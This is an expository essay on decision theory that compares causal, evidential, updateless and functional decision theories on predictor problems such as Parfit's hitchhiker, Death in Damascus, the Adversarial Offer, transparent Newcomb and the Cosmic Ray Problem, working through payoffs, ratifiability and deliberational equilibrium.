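The formal version starts from models of the world that leave out the traveller's decision procedure. There are three of them: she is in the desert at the start, she is in town at the end, or she is in the desert at the end. Each model goes with a sequence of observations. Leong includes the statement of the problem in that sequence, as though an oracle had told her the rules. A function f takes a sequence of observations o and returns a number that stands for one of the models. Her decision procedure d takes the number and returns an act. If the number for "in town at the end" is 2, then

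- for a traveller who always pays, d(2) = pay
- for a traveller who never pays, d(2) = don't pay.

Let o be what a paying traveller would observe on reaching town. The perfect driver's forecast about any traveller is then

d(f(o)).

Giving the procedure a number as input prevents the contradiction. No consistent model has the traveller who never pays in town, so her procedure could not be given such a model, but it can be given the number 2, just as a computer program can be given any input of the right type. The driver works out that her procedure returns "don't pay" and leaves her in the desert. He has correctly predicted her response without ever having to suppose that she was in town.

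This also explains what it means to commit to an action in an impossible situation. If the traveller who never pays did receive the input for town, she would conclude that the situation was impossible according to her model of the world. But her model could be wrong, and she would still have to do something. The input also includes the statement that the driver is perfect, so her procedure can respond differently to a perfect driver and a fallible one, which answers the complaint about small error rates.

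The method needs care when several sequences of observations fit the same model. A traveller might respond differently to two views of the same town, and the forecast would then depend on which view the driver had in mind. Leong addresses this by describing the world in more detail, so that the description includes what the traveller observes.

After rereading Dai's account of UDT, Leong found that it already used nearly the same device, and *A Short Note on UDT* makes the connection explicit. A UDT policy assigns an output to every input, including inputs that the agent will never receive because of how it would respond to them. This also works for the transparent Newcomb problem under the full-box rule. A perfect predictor never shows a full box to somebody who would take both boxes, but it can still look up how she would respond to a full box.

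### Objections to Leong's account

In the comments on *A Short Note on UDT*, one participant agreed that something is wrong with the hitchhiker problem as Leong understood it, and thought that UDT could not handle it either. But the commenter objected that people usually understand the problem differently, treating the desert and the town as separate scenes that can each be described without first checking that they fit together. One can then imagine a traveller in town who remembers that the driver expected her not to pay and did not take her there. The commenter granted that this scene is impossible too, but argued that one should reason about it directly because it still contains a traveller who can decide what to do. The commenter thought that replacing the scene with observations is easier to describe but harder to use in unfamiliar examples.

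Leong answered that a traveller who never pays could work out that her memory was impossible. To keep reasoning, she would need a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not imply every statement. Not every agent can reason this way, there are probably several such logics, and someone would have to justify choosing one. But every real agent does something when it receives an input, even if it only crashes.

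A second objection in the same discussion was that an observation becomes a mere index for looking up a decision, and its information about the world is lost. Leong replied that the index is not arbitrary, because any traveller who could be in town would take those observations to mean that she was there, and the driver uses the same observations to test a traveller who could not be. This is a good reply, but it weakens Leong's claim that it is meaningless to ask what an agent would do in an impossible situation. If the input represents being in town, the traveller's response to it seems a reasonable answer to that question.

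Even when the forecast is defined, a perfect predictor creates a difficulty for the chooser, which Leong discusses in *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* (2019). If a perfect predictor follows the full-box rule and the chooser sees a full box, she can deduce that she will take only that box. No other act is consistent with the problem, so there is nothing left to ask about what she should do. Some people reply that she might be a simulation inside the predictor, and so could still take both boxes. Leong points out that the predictor may have reached its forecast by general reasoning, without fully simulating her.

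Leong proposes erasing the chooser's knowledge that the box is full, along with any information about what she will decide. The comparison is then between an agent that sees a full box and takes one box and an agent that sees an empty box and takes two. The first does better, so Leong endorses one-boxing. A defender of two-boxing can answer that this changes the question, since the chooser wanted to know what to do when she could see that the box was full.

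The comparison also leaves out the contrarian. Leong says that those who one-box see the million and receive it, but under the full-box rule a contrarian takes one box and it is empty. What an agent gets therefore depends on how it would respond to seeing a full box, as well as on how many boxes it takes.

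## When causal decision theory acts against a prediction

An agent that cannot see a prediction cannot knowingly contradict it, but it may still have a belief about the prediction and choose the act that would have the highest payoff if that belief were true. When the payoffs reward a mismatch, the agent is trying to prove the predictor wrong, but the predictor may have foreseen the attempt. CDT recommends this kind of guesswork in some problems, and the agent often ends up doing what was predicted. In other problems, CDT recommends openly contradicting a prediction the agent can see, which leaves the predictor no way to be right.

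### Death in Damascus with a closed book

*Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Gibbard and Harper 1978) introduced the standard example of guesswork, Death in Damascus, a variant of a story in W. Somerset Maugham's play *Sheppey* (1933). Death looks surprised to meet a man in Damascus and tells him to expect a visit the next day. The man rides overnight to Aleppo, where Death already had an appointment with him.

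Gibbard and Harper add that Death works from an appointment book written weeks earlier from highly reliable predictions. The man dies if and only if the book lists the city he is in. He knows how the book works but not which city it lists.

The post *[Error]: Statistical Death in Damascus* sets the value of survival at 1,000 and the cost of the journey at 1. (Its author later withdrew a calculation further on in the post, which does not affect these payoffs.)

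| | Damascus is in the book | Aleppo is in the book |
|---|---|---|
| Man stays in Damascus | 0 | 1,000 |
| Man flees to Aleppo | 999 | −1 |

Let q be the man's credence, or degree of belief, that Aleppo is in the book. CDT holds q fixed while he compares the two cities, because nothing he does now can change the entry. The expected payoffs are

- staying: 1,000q
- fleeing: 1,000(1 − q) − 1 = 999 − 1,000q

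Staying is better when 1,000q > 999 − 1,000q, or q > 0.4995, and fleeing is better when q is below 0.4995. More generally, if survival is worth v and the journey reduces the payoff by c, the threshold is (v − c)/(2v).

Suppose the man starts with q at 0.3. Fleeing is then worth 699 and staying 300, so he decides to flee. But his decision is evidence about the book. If Death is right about 99% of people who flee and 99% of people who stay, a man who is sure he will flee should raise q to 0.99. Staying is now worth 990 and fleeing 9, so he changes his mind. Once he is sure he will stay, q falls to 0.01. Staying is then worth 10 and fleeing 989, so he wants to flee again.

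Philosophers call this decision instability. It does not require an especially good predictor. If Death is equally likely to be right whichever city the man chooses, neither city is a stable choice once that probability is above 0.5005.

Each time the man changes his mind, he acts against the prediction he currently thinks Death made, but whichever city he ends up in was probably the one in the book.

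MIRI's anonymous correspondent, who suspected that such problems are inconsistent, argued that when a CDT agent faces a supposedly infallible Death, either Death is not certain to find her, she has false beliefs about what she will do, or she fails to make the best response to her beliefs. The argument is sound if she must be certain of her own choice and "best response" is defined as in CDT. If she knows she will flee to Aleppo, she knows Death will be there, and CDT then ranks Damascus higher. But the story contains no contradiction as long as she is unsure what she will do. Nate Soares, who replied for MIRI, preferred to reject CDT's notion of a best response. He added that a machine built to follow the CDT formula exactly would loop forever or crash on this problem.

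### When Death names the city

If Death reads the entry aloud, and the man is certain that Death is reading it correctly, he is in the same position as if he had read the book himself before setting out. If the entry is Damascus, fleeing is worth 999 and staying is worth nothing, so he flees. If it is Aleppo, staying is worth 1,000 and fleeing is worth −1, so he stays. His policy is therefore contrarian, and no announcement can be correct.

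The instability disappears once the man has heard the book's entry, because his plan to flee was evidence about the entry only while he did not know it. He can now settle on the other city without second thoughts. But if the journey cost more than 1,000, he would stay in Damascus even after hearing that Death expected him there, and Death could truthfully announce Damascus.

Death can avoid making false announcements by speaking only to people who will still die after hearing them. The Alignment Forum reference page *Death in Damascus* similarly notes that Death cannot warn everyone who is about to die, whatever their policies, and still always be right. For example, someone who would die if he stayed in Damascus might respond to a warning by fleeing to Aleppo, where he would survive. An updateless agent would ask how Death decides whom to speak to before deciding how to respond.

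Gallow argues in *Decision and foreknowledge* that knowing the consequences of one's choice in advance poses no new problems for CDT. Some of the alleged problems are old ones in a new form, and others are problems for theories of what would have happened if things had been different. On this view, the announced city shows no special weakness in CDT, even though the man appears to have been told his own future. He can accept that Damascus is in the book without accepting that he will be in Damascus. If he also accepted that he will be there, he would have no reason to expect that he would decide to flee, although CDT would still recommend it. His decision to flee would then show that he had been wrong to trust the announcement as a forecast.

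### Ratifiable choices

When the book stays closed, one repair is to ask which choices an agent could still endorse after learning that it was going to make them. Richard Jeffrey called such choices ratifiable. To test an act, the agent supposes that it knows it will do that act, revises its beliefs about the prediction, and checks whether the act is still at least as good as the others. In the version relevant here, the agent uses CDT to compare the acts.

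Neither city passes. If the man knows that he will flee, he thinks that Death is probably in Aleppo and would rather stay. If he knows that he will stay, he would rather flee. Ratifiability explains why he cannot settle down, but it does not tell him where to go. (Tossing a coin would be ratifiable if Death could not foresee how it landed.)

Schwarz considers this lack of guidance a defect. He wants decision theory to provide instructions for building an ideal agent, and these should cover as many situations as possible, including those where no option is ratifiable.

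### Deliberation that ends in indecision

Brian Skyrms described how an agent's beliefs about its own choice could change while it deliberates. At each moment, the agent works out which acts have a higher expected payoff than it currently expects from the problem overall, and raises its probability of doing them. Skyrms said that a rule of this kind "seeks the good". The new probabilities change the agent's beliefs about the prediction and therefore the expected payoffs, which the agent then recalculates.

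Let f be the man's probability that he will flee. If Death is right 99% of the time, then q = 0.99f + 0.01(1 − f). The table shows one way he might deliberate, shifting f towards the better city by 0.4, then 0.2, then 0.1.

| Probability of fleeing (f) | Credence that Aleppo is in the book (q) | Value of staying | Value of fleeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.206 | 206 | 793 |
| 0.60 | 0.598 | 598 | 401 |
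| 0.40 | 0.402 | 402 | 597 |
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 500 | 499 |

If his adjustments keep shrinking in a suitable way, he approaches an equilibrium of the deliberation, where q is 0.4995. Both cities are then worth 499.5, so he has no reason to adjust further. Armendt (2019) notes in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* that the swings in the table occur because the man revises his beliefs in separate steps. If he revises them continuously, he reaches the equilibrium without swinging.

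Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce both give this equilibrium a special status. As Armendt recounts, Arntzenius holds that an ideally rational agent must always be in equilibrium, so the step-by-step process serves only to show that an equilibrium exists. He treats acting in that state as performing a mixture of the two acts, weighted by the agent's beliefs about what it will do. Joyce holds that an agent should not decide while free information that bears on the decision is still available. In an unstable problem, the agent's own deliberation provides such information until it reaches equilibrium. At that point the two cities are tied, and the agent may pick either. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, argues that the appeal to mixed decisions often relies on an incorrect calculation of expected utility, and tentatively defends Joyce's proposal instead.

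Armendt thinks that CDT needs neither addition. On his account, CDT evaluates acts by the agent's beliefs at each moment, and the right act is the one that is best by the agent's beliefs when deliberation ends. So a man may flee if he has to leave after one round of thought, but stay if he has time for two. When the problem is complicated and thinking it through takes a lot of time or effort, Armendt recommends recognising that deliberation will end in a tie and simply picking an act.

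Armendt uses this view to answer Andy Egan, who offered unstable problems as counterexamples to CDT. In one of them, Mary is considering whether to shoot her rival. Hitting him is worth 10, missing −10 and not shooting 0. A brain lesion causes most attempted murders and also makes the shooter miss. Mary initially thinks she won't shoot, so she probably lacks the lesion and would probably hit. CDT recommends shooting, and Egan objects that this is irrational because a person who shoots should expect to miss. Armendt replies that once Mary expects to miss, CDT no longer recommends shooting. Egan's objection combines a recommendation based on her earlier beliefs with her later beliefs.

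This answers the objection that CDT tells Mary to do what she currently expects to turn out worse. It is less helpful for working out what Mary should do, since the answer may depend on when she stops thinking. Arntzenius counts foreseeable regret against an act, while Joyce and Armendt accept that in some problems every act brings foreseeable regret.

### Whether the undecided agent is predictable

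At equilibrium, the man thinks he has about an even chance of escaping. Whether he is right depends on how he breaks the tie and on what Death knows about it. Suppose he always breaks ties by choosing the alphabetically first city. A Death who knew this would write Aleppo in the book, and the man would end up with −1 after expecting 499.5.

The equilibrium describes how uncertain the agent is about its own act, and the predictor may not share that uncertainty. An agent can follow one of the deliberation models exactly and still be easy to predict. This doesn't make the problem contradictory, because the man never sees the forecast.

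In *Death in Damascus*, this can lose the man money. Besides choosing a city, he may buy a $1 ticket that pays $11 if he survives. At equilibrium he thinks he has about a 50% chance of surviving, so he values the ticket at about $5.50 and buys it. If Death always finds him, the ticket never pays. His deliberation has stopped him from changing cities, but he still gives himself a chance of survival that he knows people in his position don't have.

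In *Dicing with death* (2017), Schwarz defends the equilibrium against a related criticism. Critics of CDT sometimes assume that a man who sees no difference between the cities could simply resolve to stay. But as soon as he leaned towards staying, CDT would favour Aleppo, so it allows him to remain only in exact indecision. Schwarz also considers a Death who predicts how the man's indecision will be resolved, in which case CDT does not license even indecision.

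The man may know as much about himself as Death does, which is a problem for the models. If he knows that he breaks ties in favour of Aleppo, being tied is evidence that he will go to Aleppo and that Death will be there, so he comes to prefer Damascus. The models can keep a predictable agent in equilibrium only if the agent does not know how it will resolve its indecision.

Indecision may also be dangerous in itself. Schwarz imagines a Death who is right only 60% of the time and whose sister immediately kills anyone who ends up unsure what to do. It seems better to just pick a city than to deliberate until one is unsure, yet neither city is ratifiable.

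In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Soares and Levinstein (2017) reject both EDT and CDT in favour of FDT. An FDT agent expects to meet Death in whichever city it chooses, so it stays in Damascus and saves the price of the journey. Soares told MIRI's correspondent that the equilibrium versions of CDT remain unsatisfactory because they still require the agent to imagine an escape that the forecast's accuracy rules out.

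Sjölander objects that Levinstein and Soares say CDT gets Death in Damascus wrong without stating how they measure a theory's performance. If the measure is what people receive, then when Death is infallible, those who stay get 0 and those who flee get −1. The theories then differ by at most 1, the cost of the journey, so a follower of CDT could reasonably regard the difference as weak evidence against CDT.

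### The Adversarial Offer

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* describes a problem in which a CDT agent gives someone else money it could have kept. This is the original Adversarial Offer, in which the boxes are closed. The seller charges $1 per box and has put $3 in each box she predicted the buyer would not buy. The buyer knows this but doesn't know which boxes contain money. Both believe that her prediction is right with probability 0.75.

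If he buys a box, the seller expected him to do so with probability 0.75, and in that case it is empty. It contains $3 with probability 0.25, so his average profit is

0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25.

He could avoid this loss by buying neither box, and EDT recommends that he do so. CDT recommends buying. Let p₁ and p₂ be his credences that the seller predicted B1 and B2, and p₀ his credence that she predicted neither. These three numbers add up to 1. B1 is full if she predicted B2 or neither, and B2 is full if she predicted B1 or neither, so

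- credence that B1 is full: p₀ + p₂
- credence that B2 is full: p₀ + p₁

These probabilities sum to 1 + p₀, which is at least 1, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more. The buyer therefore expects a profit of at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 from that box.

Both figures are correct, but they are based on different beliefs. Suppose he is certain that the seller expected him to buy something, and thinks B1 and B2 equally likely. He then expects each box to contain $1.50 on average. When he buys B1, his purchase is evidence that she predicted it, so he now expects the box to contain only $0.75 on average, less than he just paid.

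As in Death in Damascus, the buyer acted against what he believed the prediction to be, without knowing it. He wanted a box that the seller did not expect him to buy, but three times out of four he bought the one she expected. If the boxes had been transparent, he would have made $2 instead.

None of the buyer's three options is ratifiable. If he knew he would buy B1, he would think B2 was full with probability at least 0.75, and the same holds with the boxes exchanged. If he knew he would buy neither, he would think each box was full with probability at least 0.75 and would expect a profit of at least $1.25 from buying one. Deliberating to equilibrium does not protect him from a loss. When he is evenly divided between the two boxes, both seem worth more than $1, so he prefers either of them to keeping his money. If the seller knows how he breaks the tie, the buyer loses money as before.

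Oesterheld and Conitzer extend the problem so that the loss becomes certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, the buyer may pay $0.20 to cancel the offer. He knows that if he does not cancel, he will follow CDT on Tuesday and buy a box. On Monday he treats that purchase as an event to forecast, and he correctly expects it to lose him $0.25 on average. He therefore pays the $0.20, although he could have kept all his money by neither cancelling the offer nor buying a box.

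### Replies on behalf of causal decision theory

A defender of CDT could deny that a seller could predict the buyer so well. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that she only needs to predict slightly better than chance. With $3 in a box, she profits on average if she is right more than two-thirds of the time. If she is right with probability ½ + ε (for any positive ε up to ½), she can still profit by replacing the $3 with an amount between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε). At 55% accuracy, for example, she could use $2.10. The CDT buyer would still expect to gain at least $0.05 by buying one of the boxes, while the seller would make an average of $1 − 0.45 × $2.10, or about $0.055, per sale.

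Most people are at least slightly predictable in games like this. By October 2020, an online program that plays rock-paper-scissors had reportedly won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds. If the buyer is a deterministic computer program and the seller has its code, she can predict it perfectly, and it would be odd to conclude from this that no such program can follow CDT. Flipping a coin whose outcome the seller could not predict would protect the buyer, but CDT never strictly prefers to do so.

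Another reply is that CDT was never meant for such problems, so doing badly on them doesn't count against it. Oesterheld and Conitzer admit that they can say little against this. But they point out that the Adversarial Offer resembles Newcomb's problem, which is supposed to show CDT at its best. Anyone who cites Newcomb's problem in favour of CDT can't easily dismiss the Adversarial Offer as irrelevant.

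The defender might instead accept the loss. Arguments that show a theory losing money are not conclusive in general, and a person's perspective can legitimately change over time. For instance, CDT favours committing to one-boxing only until the predictor has examined the agent, and the examination explains the change. In the version with the Monday offer, however, nothing comparable happens between the two choices, because the predictor already made its prediction on Sunday. The CDT agent disagrees with itself only because it treats its present choice differently from a later one.

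Oesterheld and Conitzer are more interested in attempts to modify CDT. Under one modification, the agent follows the policy that CDT would have chosen beforehand. On Monday, buying nothing on either day is better than paying to cancel, so this agent avoids the certain loss. But it is unclear at which earlier point the policy should be chosen. Suppose the agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, the predictor scans its brain on Friday, and it faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. If the agent follows the policy that CDT would have chosen before its first decision, the trivial choice about the peppermint turns it from a two-boxer into a one-boxer. The modification also makes no difference to the original Adversarial Offer, where the agent makes only one choice, after the prediction.

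A more promising change is to let the buyer have several probability distributions at once. In one of them B1 is probably empty, and in another B2 is. He judges each option by its expected profit under the distribution that is worst for it. This is negative for each box, so he buys neither. In Newcomb's problem the same agent takes both boxes, because two-boxing is $1,000 better under every distribution. The drawback of this solution is that the buyer turns down both boxes while knowing that at least one contains $3.

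Jack Spencer and Ian Wells argued that CDT takes a risk in certain unstable problems where the rational choice is to play safe. According to Oesterheld and Conitzer, one of these problems, the Frustrater, is even closer to the Adversarial Offer than Death in Damascus is. Solomon (2025) defends CDT in *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated*, replying that it recommends the risky option only if the agent is risk-neutral. Followers of CDT can therefore adopt a risk-averse version of the theory, or argue that risk aversion is irrational, and so playing safe is too.

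It is doubtful that this would work well against the Adversarial Offer. The buyer in that problem is risk-neutral by stipulation, but a cautious buyer who saw an even chance of gaining $2 or losing $1 might decline. Once he expects to decline, though, he thinks each box is full with probability at least 0.75, so he would have to be much more risk-averse to keep declining. That would be hard to justify when he can lose only $1.

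Oesterheld and Conitzer conclude that the Adversarial Offer is a devastating counterexample to CDT in its usual form. The arithmetic does show that a predictable, risk-neutral CDT agent with a single probability distribution loses money on average by buying boxes. But someone who thinks, like Joyce's Rachel, that an act should be judged only by its effects under the agent's present beliefs can still call each purchase rational. The buyer could have walked away without losing anything, however, so he cannot say, as Rachel can, that the predictor left him with nothing better.

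### Why Newcomb's problem is stable

In Newcomb's problem, CDT settles on two-boxing because its $1,000 advantage does not depend on q, the credence that the large box is full. As the agent becomes more confident that it will take both boxes, q falls, but the agent has no reason to reconsider. In Death in Damascus, where q is the credence that Death is in Aleppo, the advantage of staying in Damascus is 2,000q − 999, which changes from positive to negative as q falls.

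If the predictor is never wrong, an agent that knows it will do *a* also knows that the predictor forecast *a*. It would therefore endorse *a* after learning that it will do *a* exactly when it would do *a* after seeing that forecast. So a CDT agent's ratifiable acts in the closed version of a problem correspond to the self-consistent predictions in the open version. Newcomb's problem has one such act, two-boxing, while Death in Damascus and the Adversarial Offer have none.

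It follows that Newcomb's problem becomes unstable if the payoffs change enough to make a chooser who sees the boxes contrarian. Suppose the large box is closed, the predictor is right 99% of the time, and a sceptic offers $1,500 for proving it wrong. Two-boxing now has an advantage of

$2,500q − $500(1 − q) = $3,000q − $500,

which is positive only when q is above one-sixth. An agent that is sure it will take both boxes has q at 0.01 and would gain $470 on average by switching to one. But if it is sure that it will take only one box, q rises to 0.99, and taking both becomes better by $2,470.

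## When evidential decision theory confirms or contradicts a prediction

An agent that follows EDT treats its own act as evidence about a hidden prediction, so it assumes a different prediction for each act it considers. It therefore doesn't try to outguess the predictor, and it avoids the instability that CDT faces in Death in Damascus. But if the agent can see the prediction before it acts, its act is no longer evidence about the prediction, and the agent may contradict the prediction as readily as a CDT agent would.

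### Hidden predictions

Let q now stand for the predictor's accuracy, meaning the probability that the forecast is right given the act the agent chooses, and suppose that q is the same for both acts. As before, u(a, p) is the payoff of act a under prediction p. If a′ is the other act, EDT's value for a is

V(a) = q × u(a, a) + (1 − q) × u(a, a′).

In Newcomb's problem, this makes one-boxing better when q is above 0.5005, the threshold that many of Gardner's readers found. In general, if the small box holds s and the large one may hold L, the threshold is ½ + s/(2L). It is close to ½ in Newcomb's problem only because $1,000 is so small compared with $1,000,000. With $100,000 in the small box, the predictor would have to be right more than 55% of the time for one-boxing to be better.

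As q approaches 1, the second term of the formula approaches zero, so V(a) approaches u(a, a). EDT's ranking of the options then depends almost entirely on the outcomes in which the prediction is true. In Newcomb's problem, these are $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing.

With the sceptic's $1,500 bonus for proving the predictor wrong, the EDT agent still takes one box, but the CDT agent can no longer settle on either act. At 99% accuracy, the bonus adds 0.01 × $1,500 = $15 to the expected value of each act, so one-boxing is worth $990,015 and two-boxing $11,015. A bonus of any size would cancel out in the same way, provided it is the same for both kinds of error.

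A large enough prize for one particular error can change EDT's choice. Suppose that taking both boxes when the large one is full paid $200 million. Two-boxing would then be worth about $2 million on average, and the EDT agent would take both boxes, even though it would still think it 99% likely that the predictor had foreseen this and left the large box empty. An EDT agent may act for the small chance of contradicting an accurate hidden prediction, but it never expects to succeed.

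In Death in Damascus, the agent doesn't even have a gamble worth taking. If Death is right 99% of the time, staying is worth 10 and fleeing is worth 9, because the chance of escape is the same in both cities and the journey reduces the payoff by 1, so the agent stays. *Death in Damascus* describes an EDT agent as one that considers itself doomed either way and picks the city where its last days will be more comfortable. Deciding to stay gives the agent no reason to reconsider, because it already took into account that Death would probably foresee the decision.

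All this depends on the agent's act being evidence about the prediction, and some evidentialists deny that it is. Ellery Eells argued that a predictor responds to the beliefs and desires that lead to an act, so an agent that already knows its own beliefs and desires learns nothing more about the prediction from the act. An EDT agent that accepts this argument, known as the tickle defence, takes both boxes. Schwarz mentions a related view, that people who are deliberating should always treat their acts as evidentially independent of the past. On this view EDT values the acts just as CDT does, so it also recommends two-boxing and no longer differs from CDT in how it treats hidden predictions.

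### Visible predictions

When both boxes are transparent, the agent also conditions on what it sees. If it sees a full box, E(U | two boxes, full) is $1,001,000 and E(U | one box, full) is $1,000,000, so it takes both boxes, as a CDT agent does. Arbital explains that if the agent's act didn't match the contents of the box, the agent would conclude that the predictor had made its first mistake, not that the agent had seen the box wrongly.

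If Death announces a city and an EDT agent trusts the announcement, the agent likewise goes to the other city. The table shows how an EDT agent behaves in each problem when a 99% accurate predictor's prediction is hidden, and what changes when the agent can see it.

| Problem | Prediction hidden | Prediction visible |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | takes one box, probably as predicted | takes both boxes, so only a forecast of two-boxing comes true |
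| Newcomb's problem with a $1,500 bonus for an error | takes one box, probably as predicted | contradicts either forecast |
| Death in Damascus | stays, probably as predicted | contradicts either forecast |

The view must be very clear for this to happen. Suppose that the glass is dirty, so that a glance gives the wrong impression once in 1,000 times, whichever act the agent goes on to choose. The large box looks full. If the agent takes only that box, the forecast and the glance agree, and the box is almost certainly full. If it takes both, the 99% accurate forecast points to an empty box and the glance to a full one. The probability that the box is full is then

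(0.01 × 0.999) / (0.01 × 0.999 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 0.91.

One-boxing is worth about $999,990 and two-boxing about $910,800, so the agent leaves the $1,000 behind even though it seems to see the million. It would take both boxes only if its glances were wrong less than about once in 100,000 times. A CDT agent would take both boxes however clear the glass was, because its choice does not change what is behind the glass.

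EDT agents do badly in the transparent problem, and they can foresee this. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) describe a version called Optional Newcomb, in which the experimenters will reveal the contents of the opaque box unless the agent pays them $1. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, an agent that looks will take both boxes and can expect $11,000. An agent that pays will take one box and can expect $989,999, so EDT recommends paying. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) object that a rational agent should never expect free information to leave it worse off.

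Isaacs and Levinstein are less troubled by this. The agent pays to keep its later self from making a choice it already regards as a mistake, and it would rather commit that later self to one-boxing for free if it could. They think EDT does worse in a case where the agent pays to tamper with a warning signal even though no later decision depends on the signal. In Optional Newcomb, the dollar at least buys a more favorable prediction. The predictor is probably right either way, so it will probably have predicted two-boxing if the agent looks and one-boxing if it doesn't.

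### Impossible acts and perfect predictors

A perfect predictor causes a different problem for EDT. A conditional probability is a ratio,

P(X | Y) = P(X and Y) / P(Y),

and it has no value if P(Y) is zero. Under the full-box rule, a predictor that cannot err never fills the box for somebody who would then take both. The agent that sees a full box wants to know what two-boxing would be worth, but "two boxes, full" has probability zero, and the value of $1,001,000 is no longer available.

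Yudkowsky and Soares define EDT so that it ignores acts with probability zero, so the agent in front of the full box has only one act to consider and takes one box without comparing it with anything. The same convention has strange results in simpler cases. An agent choosing between $1 and $100 that is certain it will take the $1 does so, because it cannot consider taking the $100. Yudkowsky and Soares credit Wolfgang Spohn with observing that sufficiently extreme beliefs can make an EDT agent do anything.

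The convention also does not determine what a perfect predictor should forecast. If the agent is sure that it would take one box on seeing a full box, two-boxing is ruled out and it takes one box, as it expected. If it is instead sure that it would take both, it regards a full box as impossible, and if it somehow saw one, it would have no probabilities with which to evaluate any act. EDT does not determine which of these expectations the agent should start with.

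A small error rate removes this difficulty. If the predictor occasionally fills the box for someone who takes both, "two boxes, full" has a positive probability and two-boxing is again worth $1,001,000. That value is the same whether the error rate is one in a hundred or one in a billion. EDT therefore recommends two-boxing at every error rate above zero, but makes no recommendation at zero.

The repair works only if the agent is also uncertain about what it will do. An agent that is certain it will take one box cannot condition on taking both, however inaccurate the predictor is. The usual way to create this uncertainty is to give the agent a tiny chance of acting by accident, and to assume that the predictor does not always foresee the accident.

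### Putting money in escrow

An EDT agent that expects to face transparent boxes would want to bind itself to one-boxing. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, uses "binding" to mean turning one's future self into an automaton that carries out the plan without making a decision. Schwarz reports that many of the one-boxers in an undergraduate class also wanted to take one box when both were transparent, reasoning that a commitment to do so would make the million likely. EDT can endorse that commitment, but it does not endorse taking one box once the agent has seen what is in both.

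A deposit could give the agent a reason to take one box while leaving the later decision to EDT. Before looking at the boxes, the agent puts $1,001 in escrow and gets it back only if it takes one box. The table gives the final payoffs, with any lost deposit subtracted.

| | Large box full | Large box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit, then one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Deposit, then both boxes | $999,999 | −$1 |

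After making the deposit, the agent prefers taking one box to taking both by $1, whatever it sees. It will therefore take one box, and a predictor that foresees both the deposit and this choice fills the box.

Whether EDT recommends the deposit depends on how the agent thinks about its later choice. Suppose the predictor is perfect and the agent looks for the best combination of deposit and act. Taking one box brings $1,000,000 with or without the deposit, so the agent has no reason to make the deposit and would decline if there were a handling fee of even one cent.

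But the agent would not take one box without the deposit. Decision theorists call it sophisticated choice when an agent plans by working out what it will later want to do. Such an agent rules out that combination, and also rules out making the deposit and then taking both boxes. That leaves $1,000,000 if it makes the deposit and $1,000 if it doesn't, so it would pay the fee.

The deposit changes the later payoffs, so an agent using sophisticated choice has to work out its later choice again with the changed amounts. EDT's usual advice to take both transparent boxes was for an agent with nothing in escrow. If the agent started from that advice, the deposit would look like a way to lose a dollar.

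Timing matters less for an EDT agent than for a CDT agent. The EDT agent makes the deposit even after the predictor has acted, provided the boxes are still covered, because making it is good evidence that the million is there. A CDT agent makes it only before the prediction, since afterwards the deposit would just cost the agent the $1,000 in the small box.

Arbital suggests that a clever agent could also profit from the forecast. The agent resolves to take one box at the end of the day if and only if the stock market has risen. If it sees a full box, it has an excellent forecast of the market and can buy options before prices move. The scheme works only if the agent keeps its resolution and so confirms the prediction. An EDT agent that still sees a full box in the evening would rather take both boxes, so it too would need a deposit or something similar.

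### The Cosmic Ray Problem

In the transparent Newcomb problem, EDT does not treat a visible forecast as a reason in itself for either choice. It can behave very differently when the forecast concerns the agent's habits and the payoff depends on something the agent cannot see. Yudkowsky and Soares describe such a case to answer a common defence of EDT, that no real agent is ever completely certain what it will do.

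An agent must choose between $1 and $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will strike the agent and make it do the opposite of what it would otherwise have done. If it learns this has happened, it has to pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up. The agent believes that it almost always takes the $1, and therefore that it takes the $100 only when a ray has struck.

No act has probability zero here, so EDT can evaluate both. Taking the $100 would be nearly conclusive evidence of a ray, so its expected value is about $100 − $1,000 = −$900. Taking the $1 has an expected value of about $1. The agent therefore takes the $1, and its belief about itself is true. If a ray does strike, the agent takes the $100, goes to hospital and loses $900 overall, as it predicted.

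The opposite belief would have come true as well.

| What the agent believes it does unless struck | Value of taking $1 | Value of taking $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Takes $1 | about $1 | about −$900 |
| Takes $100 | about −$999 | about $100 |

An EDT agent with firm beliefs of this kind follows a conforming policy, so two predictions are self-consistent. An informant it trusts could choose to announce either one and would be right, but one of the announcements would cost the agent $99.

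CDT and FDT agents contradict the harmful announcement. Neither the agent's movement nor the output of its decision procedure affects cosmic rays, so both acts carry the same tiny chance of a hospital bill, and taking the $100 is better by $99. If someone tells such an agent that it takes the $100 only when struck, it takes the $100 even when not struck, so the statement is false. A CDT or FDT agent therefore cannot face the case as described and have true beliefs about itself. The only correct forecast of its undisturbed choice is that it takes the $100.

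This is consistent with what EDT does in front of transparent boxes, where the agent has already seen the only thing besides its act that affects the payoff. In this case the agent does not know whether a ray has struck, and the warning makes its act strong evidence about that.

A defender of EDT can ask how the agent came to be so sure of taking the $1. Suppose that the chance of a ray is one in a million, and let c be the agent's probability that it will take the $100 if no ray strikes. When it considers taking the $100, its probability of having been struck is

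0.000001(1 − c) / [0.000001(1 − c) + 0.999999c].

If c is as low as 1%, this is about one in 10,000, which adds only ten cents to the expected cost of taking the $100, so the agent takes it. The agent prefers the $1 only if c is below about nine in a million. An agent that has never faced the problem has no evidence for such an extreme belief, and one that starts with ordinary doubts about itself will soon have a record of taking the $100.

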